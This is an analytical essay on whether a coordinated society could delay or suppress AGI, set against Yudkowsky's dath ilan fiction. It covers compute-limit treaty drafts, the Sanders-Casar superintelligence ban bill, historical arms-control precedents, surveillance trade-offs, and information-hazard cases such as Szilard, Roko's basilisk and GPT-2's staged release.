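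The second premise is plainly true. The first is hard to deny if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky thinks. If the danger is small, a competent society might keep developing AGI, because during a delay people would also die of diseases that AGI could cure.

Many people who know a lot about AI think the danger is smaller than Yudkowsky does. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A coworker of Yudkowsky's acknowledged in 2022 that most people working full-time on alignment were far more optimistic than he was. A society that believed them could keep building AGI without any failure of coordination. That might be a terrible mistake, but better incentives wouldn't necessarily correct it.

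Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that incentives affect beliefs too. AI companies hire people who are comfortable building AGI and pay them very well, which must have some influence on what they believe. But people who expect a catastrophe are also more likely to take jobs warning about one, and a commenter on Aaronson's review complained that Yudkowsky suspects everyone's incentives except his own.

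Yudkowsky warns that anybody who relaxes a little can come up with an inadequacy argument about almost anything. His case against the Bank of Japan had support that the case about AGI lacks. Prominent economists agreed with him, he used standard theory, and the results of a change in policy arrived soon afterward. There is no accepted theory of how likely AGI is to kill everyone, and if it does, nobody will be alive to confirm the prediction.

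The third premise is more plausible if the danger is moderate. Suppose the leaders of an AI company value the present world at 100 and a world in which they have safely built AGI at 120. Everyone else gains less from the company's success and values that world at 105. They all value extinction at 0.

| Chance that AGI kills everyone | Value of building it to the leaders | Value of building it to everyone else |
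| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 118 | 103 |
| 10% | 108 | 95 |
| 50% | 60 | 53 |
| 95% | 6 | 5 |

If the risk is 2 percent, everyone gains from building AGI, but if it is 10 percent, the leaders still gain while everyone else loses. The people who decide whether to build it then benefit from making a bad decision. This is inadequacy in Yudkowsky's sense, and it doesn't depend on his estimate of the risk.

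If the chance of catastrophe is 95 percent, the leaders lose almost everything too, so greed can't explain why they would go ahead. Either they don't believe the estimate, or they expect a rival to build AGI anyway and would rather have 6 than 5. The more certain the catastrophe, the more their decision has to be explained by disagreement about the risk or a race they can't escape. These numbers are made up, but the pattern holds whenever the builders stand to gain more than the public.

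MacAskill's comment suggests a more modest first premise, that a competent society would make sure it could slow AI down if necessary. People could accept that whether they put the risk at 5 percent or 95 percent.

### Would cleverer people do any better?

A reader of the 2021 question-and-answer session objected that making everyone as clever as Yudkowsky wouldn't help, because people would just get better at their existing roles. Cleverer officials at the FDA would catch more mistakes in drug applications, cleverer drug companies would hide their mistakes better, and patients would be no better off. The reader suspected that some things work today only because regulators get tired and police officers forget some of the laws. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, an essay critical of the idea, restates the general claim that even perfectly rational people can see a better outcome and be unable to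 reach it.

The reply was that widely shared understanding would eliminate many of these traps. Officials couldn't win support for housing rules that backfire if the average voter understood supply and demand, and the FDA couldn't present delay as pure caution to patients who understood the harm done by slow drug approval. Somebody conceded that this might be right, and thought it a pity that evolution hadn't made people that smart.

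Whether understanding a trap helps people escape it depends on the trap. Suppose a hundred people use a website for classified ads that is worth 6 to each of them. A new site would be worth 10 to each user if at least sixty people joined, and nothing otherwise. Anyone who moves alone loses 6. But they could sign a pledge to move once sixty people have signed. Signing is safe because nobody has to move until enough others are coming, and those who move get 10. The Visitor's people do this so routinely that they have a word for it, which the Visitor can best translate as "Kickstarter". For the pledge to work, people have to understand it and trust whoever counts the signatures, and better education would help with both.

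A pledge isn't enough when people would gain by breaking it. In the table above, a company leader who puts the danger at 95 percent would keep a promise to stop if the others did, because stopping is worth 100 and building is worth 6. A leader who puts it at 10 percent would do best by continuing in secret after everyone else had stopped. Clever people could foresee this and set up inspections and penalties, but besides a shared grasp of game theory, they would need either an institution able to enforce the agreement or a shared belief that the danger is very high.

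Commenters on *Don't sleep on Coordination Takeoffs* worried that people who get better at acting together might use the skill to spread a religion by force, or to pursue a well-meant goal that turns out to be a mistake. One added that prediction markets won't get anybody out of a bad equilibrium. Even if a market shows that a policy would work, officials who would lose by adopting it still have no reason to do so. Dath ilan largely escapes these problems because Yudkowsky made its people both decent and clever.

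### The United States in late 2026

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after that deadline.

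This is almost nothing by dath ilan's standard, since the highest Keeper asked for whole technologies to slow down or stop, though it is a start by MacAskill's. A government can't sensibly decide to slow AI down unless it knows what the companies have built, and auditors could help it find out. But an auditor who found something alarming under a voluntary agreement would still have to persuade the company to act on it.

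The public is more cautious about AI than current policy is. AP-NORC's "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" (October 2026) found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. This gives the third premise some support, since you would expect it if the builders gain more than everyone else. The support is limited because people can think AI is moving too fast when their worry is jobs or schools, and few of those polled have studied extinction risk.

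There may be little time to build anything stronger. "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (AI Futures Project, November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. If so, auditors hired at the end of December would have at most a year before it arrived.

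## Could a coordinated society suppress AGI research indefinitely?

People who want to hold AGI back disagree about how long to do so. Some want a pause for a set time or until some practical step is complete, such as setting up a regulator. Others want a delay until researchers have solved alignment, however long that takes. Others want a permanent ban.

Dath ilan is attempting a delay. Real campaigns can be harder to classify, because a "prohibition" sounds permanent even when it is meant to be temporary. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

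A government might manage a six-month pause even if it could never sustain one for six years. A permanent ban has to outlast every government. Nobody can know at the start whether a delay will have to last five years or two hundred.

### How reliable would it have to be?

Even a 1 percent chance of failure each year would leave only about a 13 percent chance (0.99^200) of suppressing AGI research for 200 years.

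| Chance of failure each year | Holds for 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.03% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 97% | 94% |

The bottom row shows roughly what dath ilan needs if its 97 percent forecast of reviving the dead is right and the project takes a century. The restrictions can have at most about a 1 in 3,300 chance of failing disastrously in any year, even if nothing else threatens Civilization. The estimate in *AI 2040* for its own agreement works out to about a 6 percent risk of failure each year.

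A ban on AGI research will eventually fail if its yearly risk of failure stays constant. It can last forever only if that risk keeps falling. If the risk starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade, the ban has about an 82 percent chance of lasting forever. The risk could fall like this if people gradually lost interest in AGI, but it won't if building one keeps getting easier.

A delay is easier to sustain than indefinite suppression because it only has to last until alignment research succeeds. If the research has a 2 percent chance of succeeding each year and the restrictions have a 1 percent chance of failing, the research has about a two-thirds chance of finishing first. For a 97 percent chance, success would have to be about 32 times as likely as failure in any given year. Dath ilan can therefore improve its odds by speeding up the research as well as by tightening the restrictions,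 which is a good reason to have a fifth of its smart people work on alignment.

Suppression is also easier to sustain if mistakes are slow to become fatal. A lapsed rule or a secret AGI project might not kill anyone for years. If something goes wrong in 1 percent of years and the authorities fix 97 percent of those failures in time, the chance of a failure they don't fix in time is 0.03 percent a year. A society with slow computers has much longer to fix failures than one where a secret project could finish in a month.

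### Why a limit on computing weakens

Most real proposals restrict the computation used to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Governments can count chips and operations, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, which makes suppression harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four of MIRI's governance researchers, cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the amount needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. Even if it only halved every year, it would fall about a thousandfold over the same period.

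The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At around 10^22 operations a week, they would take about 100 weeks to reach the limit. The table shows how long the same chips would take to train an equally capable model in later years.

| Years after the limit begins | If the computation needed halves each year | If it falls to a third each year |
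| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 weeks | 100 weeks |
| 3 | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 3 weeks | 3 days |
| 10 | 16 hours | 17 minutes |

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that many of the efficiency gains appear only at large scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly than people had assumed. This would make a limit on computing easier to enforce, since anyone hiding from inspectors has to work at small scale.

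On the other hand, AI is now speeding up AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. If training methods also improved twice as fast, they would make two years' progress in one, and the computation needed would fall ninefold each year.

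Governments could keep lowering the limit to match. At the threefold rate, it would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 in a little over four years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and they think it would be wrong to try.

They therefore want to ban some research as well. They like this part of the plan least, but limiting chips while methods improve only delays AGI by a few years. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of normal progress. A completely different approach to AI might hardly need special chips.

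Dath ilan slows down the chips themselves, which is a stronger measure than limiting how many a person can own. For their draft international agreement, MIRI's researchers considered a similar measure, having countries dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They instead left the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI, accepting that a cheater could move faster. But even slow chips would become dangerous if training methods improved enough, so dath ilan also has to control ideas.

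### What suppression requires

| Need | How dath ilan meets it | How a treaty might |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Pervasive electronic surveillance | Chip registers, inspectors, spies and whistleblowers |
| Enforcement | One world government | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Agreement among rivals | It has no foreign rivals | The United States and China agree first and bring in the others |
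| Control of published methods | Silence, kept by people who respect information hazards | A legal ban on some research |
| Political renewal | A few insiders keep agreeing | Every new government keeps agreeing |

On Earth, every serious rival would have to agree to stop. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't make anyone else stop, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

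Detecting secret AGI research is hard even for a world government. If a hundred people over the years each started a secret project that would succeed unless stopped, the authorities would have to miss each one no more than 0.03 percent of the time to have a 97 percent chance of stopping them all. A system that sensitive would also accuse innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one person in ten thousand each year, a population of a billion would include 100,000 new false suspects every year.

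Dath ilan's own rules make political renewal difficult, since every worldwide regulation needs a new owner when its Legislator retires. If Legislators served for twenty years, a regulation would need five new owners per century. Even with a 99 percent chance of finding one each time, it would have only a 95 percent chance of lasting the century, which is already below 97 percent. The AGI policy may be exempt, since reading it aloud in public would reveal it. The stories don't show how one generation of leaders passes the policy to the next, or what happens if a newly elected Legislator hears the secret and disagrees.

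### Two plans for a treaty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods. If a country built an illegal data center and ignored warnings, other countries would have to be willing to destroy it, even at the risk of war. Among other things, they hope the delay would allow time to make people smarter, as dath ilan has done, so that they can solve alignment.

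Drafts of such treaties already existed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The agreement that MIRI's researchers published two years later is far more detailed, and gives numbers for most of its limits:

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training a new model with over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
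| Further training of an existing model with over 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with over 10^22 FLOP but below those limits | Needs approval and may be monitored |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Owning more than 16 H100s' worth of connected chips | Only in a declared, monitored site |

The upper limit is below what developers were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, used about three times that limit. Existing models have a lower limit because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these were free to download, so no treaty could recall them, but it could try to limit how much people improve them.

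Countries would have 120 days to find their large chip clusters, move them to declared sites and register them. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. The sites would be close enough to international airports for inspectors to arrive within 12 hours.

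A company that wanted to do a monitored training run would hand over its code and data for inspection. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the company used only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method could be a sign of secret research. The treaty could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so governments could interview many of them.

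The United States and China would initially run the agreement together, and both would have to approve any change, so the restrictions would be hard to tighten as well as to lift. The agreement's director could lower the limits in an emergency, but the change would expire after thirty days unless both governments approved it. If training methods kept improving despite the research ban, the two governments would have to keep agreeing on lower limits.

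MIRI's researchers suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have demonstrated success for years and there is an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. They expect this could take decades.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* depends on countries stopping before they train an AI that can do much of AI research. Once such a model exists, limiting training isn't enough, because anyone running the model can use it to find better methods. Governments would also have to control how people use finished models, and the draft doesn't set out a way to do this. METR's finding suggests that the late 2025 draft would already need these controls.

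### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it hasn't become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one. The department would also work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad.

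*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. AGI would meet that definition, as would any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

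The bill would also ban any AI with even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to deceive people, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason points out that the sponsors said in September that current models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their own account the ban would cover AI already in use. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

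The sponsors may want a broad ban, but Casar told Roll Call that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. Courts would have to decide how good a model must be at research before it "automates" research. The MIRI draft avoids this argument by counting operations, which are easy to define but are a weaker measure of what a model can do. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it.

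Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the world may need a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone because the country would fall behind. He prefers Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build more powerful systems once they had demonstrated to a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. This would turn the ban into a delay and give companies a reason to pay for safety research.

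A "permanent" American ban would last only until Congress repealed it. For the ban to have a 97 percent chance of lasting a century, or fifty Congresses, the chance of repeal in each Congress could be at most about 0.06 percent. President Trump is also hostile to international control. The week the bill was introduced, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

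### Has anyone held back a technology for this long?

Katja Grace made the best-known case that slowing AI is possible in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought people worried about AI had dismissed the idea too quickly. Societies have held back many valuable technologies, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and much medical research, often without meaning to. She noted that hardly any countries had tried to gain an advantage by genetically modifying their people, and that it didn't take a treaty to stop them.

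Grace also disputed the comparison with an arms race. Countries race to get a weapon because having it helps them. If an AGI is likely to kill whoever builds it, a country gains very little by being first.

This depends on the leaders believing that AGI is dangerous. Her examples also differ from AI in how soon they bring benefits. A company can earn money from each improvement to its models, while a country that improved its children's genes would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up. Nora Belrose raised two other problems in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Researchers learn about alignment by studying powerful models, so a pause could slow alignment research too. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, and AI could advance very suddenly when it ended. Dath ilan partly avoids the second problem by slowing chip development, but it still faces the first unless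 the Basement has better computers than everyone else.

Human cloning is one of the most encouraging precedents. Scottish scientists announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Many countries forbid it, but these bans are easy to keep because cloning a person would be dangerous for the child and give nobody much of an advantage. Gene editing is less encouraging. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. China sent him to prison for three years, which may have deterred others, but the twins had already been born.

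The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a treaty can fail when nobody checks compliance. The Soviet Union helped create it, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop the weapons it banned. Western governments learned the scale of the program only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. A secret AI project would need electricity and chips, which are easier to detect than vats of bacteria, but it would become harder to detect as the amount of computation needed fell.

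The record on nuclear weapons is better, though not good enough for AGI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and far fewer countries have the bomb than people once feared. But since the treaty took effect in 1970, India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons, and South Africa built six before dismantling them. The world can survive a few extra nuclear powers, whereas MIRI's researchers say that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once.

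| Treaty | In force | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan pulled out |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States pulled out |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States pulled out, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970–present | North Korea left and built a bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975–present | The Soviet Union cheated for years |

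These five treaties have been in force for about 180 years in total, and three have collapsed. At that rate, 1.7 percent a year, a new treaty would have about a 19 percent chance of lasting a century. Five well-known treaties are a small and unrepresentative sample, but the estimate is generous in counting the last two as successes.

No precedent could show that people can do what dath ilan needs. A treaty that had lasted a hundred years without failing could easily still have a 1 or 2 percent chance of failing each year. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk was as low as 0.03 percent, you would need about 10,000 years without a failure, roughly as long as the ban on thinking machines has lasted in *Dune*. The historical record gives some support to a pause or a delay of a few decades. For anything much longer, people would have to rely on the design of the system.

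### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom gave a general argument for drastic controls in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We haven't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes mostly to luck.

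Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from some metal, a battery and two sheets of glass. Physicists couldn't have ruled this out before they understood nuclear reactions. Most people would never use such a bomb, but a few out of billions would. Destroying the knowledge would be very hard, and banning glass probably wouldn't be enough.

Nick Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, we will at some point find something that makes devastation extremely likely, unless we leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts: governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that require countries to cooperate, and people have a wide variety of motives. To escape it, we would probably need much better policing, much better global government,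 or both.

Building an AGI today takes huge data centers that inspectors can find. If the computation needed kept falling until anyone could train an AGI at home, a society could prevent it only by watching everybody or by making sure that hardly anyone knew how. Dath ilan uses both methods to some extent.

Bostrom describes surveillance that might be necessary, in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would look for suspicious behavior and alert an officer, who could intervene at once. Bostrom doesn't recommend building this now and warns that such a system would be risky even if nobody intended to abuse it.

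The hypothesis leaves open whether AGI is a black ball. It also makes the case for controls hard to limit, because a future invention might always be worse than the ones we know about. The highest Keeper made a similar argument when she asked for surveillance before saying what it was for.

### Could anyone end the surveillance?

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments have tended to end because new leaders were less committed than the old ones and because people could see that freer countries were doing better. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer countries to see, and the government could use surveillance to find out which future leaders had doubts. Caplan thought there was a 5 percent chance that such a government would arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more.

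Suppose surveillance cuts the yearly risk of an AGI disaster from 1 percent to 0.1 percent but adds a 0.3 percent yearly risk of permanent tyranny. Over a century, the chance of either falls from 63 percent to 33 percent. If the added risk of tyranny were above 0.9 percent, surveillance would raise the combined risk. These figures are invented, and someone who considers tyranny less bad than extinction would accept a higher risk of it. But an argument for surveillance that counts only the reduction in AGI risk is incomplete.

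MIRI's researchers answer that racing ahead is even more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is coming soon, but a weaker defense of controls that last for centuries, because the risk of abuse accumulates for as long as the controls exist. It is also a better argument for inspecting data centers than for watching people at home, and enforcement under the draft may have to extend beyond data centers if research continues in secret.

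A government that suppresses AGI also gains a monopoly on the means to build it. If a dictator took over dath ilan, he would have the surveillance system, the best researchers and the theory of the Limited Creation. He could build an AI to keep himself in power, and nobody outside the project would know enough to object.

Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would watch each other, so neither government could easily use the agreement as cover for its own project. The rivalry that makes such a treaty hard to sign would also check the people running it. Dath ilan has the Meta-Keepers and yearly rehearsals for revolution as checks, but no foreign country that could notice something was wrong.

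## Information hazards in real AI research

Several groups on Earth have tried to keep their own AI research secret without waiting for a treaty. Much of their vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom, who later proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorts the ways in which true information can do harm into types. These matter most for AI:

| What gets out | Bostrom's term | Bostrom's example | An example from AI |
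| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A detailed method | Data hazard | Blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon | Code that trains models faster |
| A general idea | Idea hazard | Using fission to make a bomb | Training a model to reason before it answers |
| News that something is possible | Idea hazard | Showing that a nuclear bomb works | Announcing that such a model works |
| A hint about what matters | Attention hazard | Worrying publicly about viral weapons | Revealing which published technique a company uses |

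News can be dangerous even when it gives no details. Suppose a company could spend $100 million looking for a training method that would earn it $500 million. If it sees a 10 percent chance of success, the search is worth $50 million on average, so it doesn't search. Then a competitor announces that it has found such a method. The company now sees an 80 percent chance of success, so the search is worth $400 million and it starts looking.

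In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning and published little about the training, but said that it had used reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results) and that more thinking time improved the answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores, and explained how to train it. DeepSeek may already have been working on such a model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much OpenAI's announcement helped.

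### Why good intentions aren't enough

*infohazard is a predominantly conflict theoretic concept*, a LessWrong post, argues that true information mostly does harm when people's interests conflict. If so, dath ilan should need few secrets, since almost everyone there wants Civilization to survive. But people who share a goal can still disagree about how to achieve it, and sometimes one mistaken person is enough to cause a disaster.

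Suppose ten people each know something dangerous, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the chance that somebody publishes is about 40 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If *N* people each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

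| People who can publish | Chance that someone does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

The risk in this example comes from the most optimistic person deciding for everyone, not from anyone being selfish or biased toward publishing. To bring the risk for ten people back down to 5 percent, each would have to make the mistake only about 0.5 percent of the time.

They could do much better by voting. If publishing required six votes out of ten, the chance of a wrong decision would be about 3 in a million. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that lets the tallest person decide, which would keep the risk at 5 percent however many people knew. But these rules only work if the people know about each other, and scientists who make the same discovery in different countries often don't.

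The 40 percent figure also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all ten reasoned identically, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the risk would be 5 percent. Dath ilani have had the same training, so the curse should affect them less than it affects us, but when they are wrong, there may be nobody who disagrees.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers would probably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include outsiders, who might have supported him. You can ask outsiders whether they want to know how badly a war is going without telling them, but this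 doesn't work for a dangerous invention, because you would have to describe it to the voters.

### Szilard and the fission papers

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented it, and looked for somebody in the British government who would keep the patent secret. The War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936 to keep it secret.

By early 1939, physicists knew that uranium atoms could split. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to cause more splits, and Szilard asked colleagues in America and France not to publish their measurements of how many were released. Enrico Fermi thought a bomb was a remote possibility but reluctantly agreed to wait. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not agree, and in April it published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split. The real figure is about 2.5, which is still enough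 for a chain reaction. The Americans then published too. Before the end of the month, physicists in Germany had written to their government about the military uses of uranium.

Others kept the same secret without knowing about Szilard's campaign. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed the extra neutrons in 1939 and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

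Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi had found that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Szilard got the result withheld over Fermi's objections. American journals began holding back fission papers later that year. German scientists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result, and relied instead on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's paper would have helped the Germans, since some of them suspected that impurities had caused their result.

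In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing about fission. He concluded from this silence that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The narrator of Yudkowsky's 2014 confession makes the same inference about AI.

Szilard's dath ilani counterpart, who consults the Keepers first, has a much easier job. Yudkowsky and Ravid say that she told Governance "eventually", so the Keepers presumably had some time to think. Szilard had to persuade each laboratory separately. If he had needed ten laboratories and each had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, he would have had only a 35 percent chance of persuading them all. In dath ilan, ten physicists who discovered fission independently would all go to the same Keepers, who could make one decision for everybody. The Keepers might decide wrongly, but having more discoverers wouldn't make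 that more likely.

### The post that Yudkowsky deleted

People use "information hazard" both for information that hurts whoever hears it, which most people would rather avoid, and for information that helps somebody endanger everyone, which some people want. Yudkowsky's best-known attempt at secrecy involved the first kind. LessWrong's *information hazards* page lists a July 2022 post in which he asks people not to use "infohazard" for the second.

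In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future benevolent superintelligence might punish people who had known about existential risk but hadn't given all their spare income to reduce it. The threat would make people give more now, so the AI would be built sooner. The threat could only work on people who had thought of it, so hearing the argument supposedly put you in danger. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

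According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong users broadly rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, punishing people for past actions uses up resources and gains it nothing. Roko was arguing that nobody should build an AI of that kind, not trying to raise money.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in capital letters, deleted the post, and banned the subject for several years. People on other websites then wrote about the idea, and many assumed that LessWrong had banned it because its users believed it. The ban made this hard for users to correct. By 2014 the basilisk had appeared in the webcomic *xkcd* and in a *Slate* article.

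Yudkowsky later said he had been shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would get people tortured, immediately posted it on the internet. Yudkowsky thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but worried that somebody might repair it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that he shouldn't have drawn attention to the post by shouting at its author if a repaired version was plausible, and that he had no reason to keep the ban if it wasn't.

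LessWrong has since lifted the ban, but Yudkowsky's opponents still use the story against him. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a hostile response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, brings up the basilisk to discredit him.

Bostrom warned in 2011 that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A reader of *A few misconceptions* responded to this sort of example by arguing that nobody hears about censorship that works. Moderators of a technology forum on Reddit had a bot that deleted every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. So the basilisk is good evidence against angry public bans, but we can't learn much from it about quiet ones.

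### MIRI stops publishing

MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless someone made a specific case for releasing them.

MIRI was trying to become less confused about alignment, and it couldn't predict where new concepts would lead. Some might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds. It guarantees a limit on your errors but won't make your computer faster, so publishing it does no harm. Others might be like probability theory, which was central to inventing software that recognizes pictures of cats, even though the theory can't recognize them by itself.

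A single discovery can speed up both alignment and AGI, so whether publishing it helps depends on which it speeds up more. Suppose AGI is 120 months away and a solution to alignment is 144 months away, so alignment will be 24 months late. If publishing a result brings AGI forward by one month and alignment by three, alignment will be only 22 months late. If it brings AGI forward by three months and alignment by one, alignment will be 26 months late. MIRI thought it might take years to find out which kind of result it had.

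It also had a psychological reason. Researchers said they flinched away from ideas they might have to worry about publishing, and thought more freely in closed rooms where everyone had agreed not to share anything. MIRI added that its unfinished thoughts weren't much use to outsiders anyway, and compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the physics into a few equations. It admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems, and called this a real drawback.

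Two years later, MIRI announced that the research behind the policy had largely failed. Secrecy may not have contributed to the failure, since most attempts at a hard problem fail. But outsiders can't tell whether MIRI kept anything dangerous from AI companies, or whether a critic could have spotted the research's problems sooner.

### GPT-2 comes out in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it for spam and fake news, so it released only a small version at first. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November.

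The delay gave OpenAI and outside researchers nine months to study misuse. OpenAI built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text. The company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

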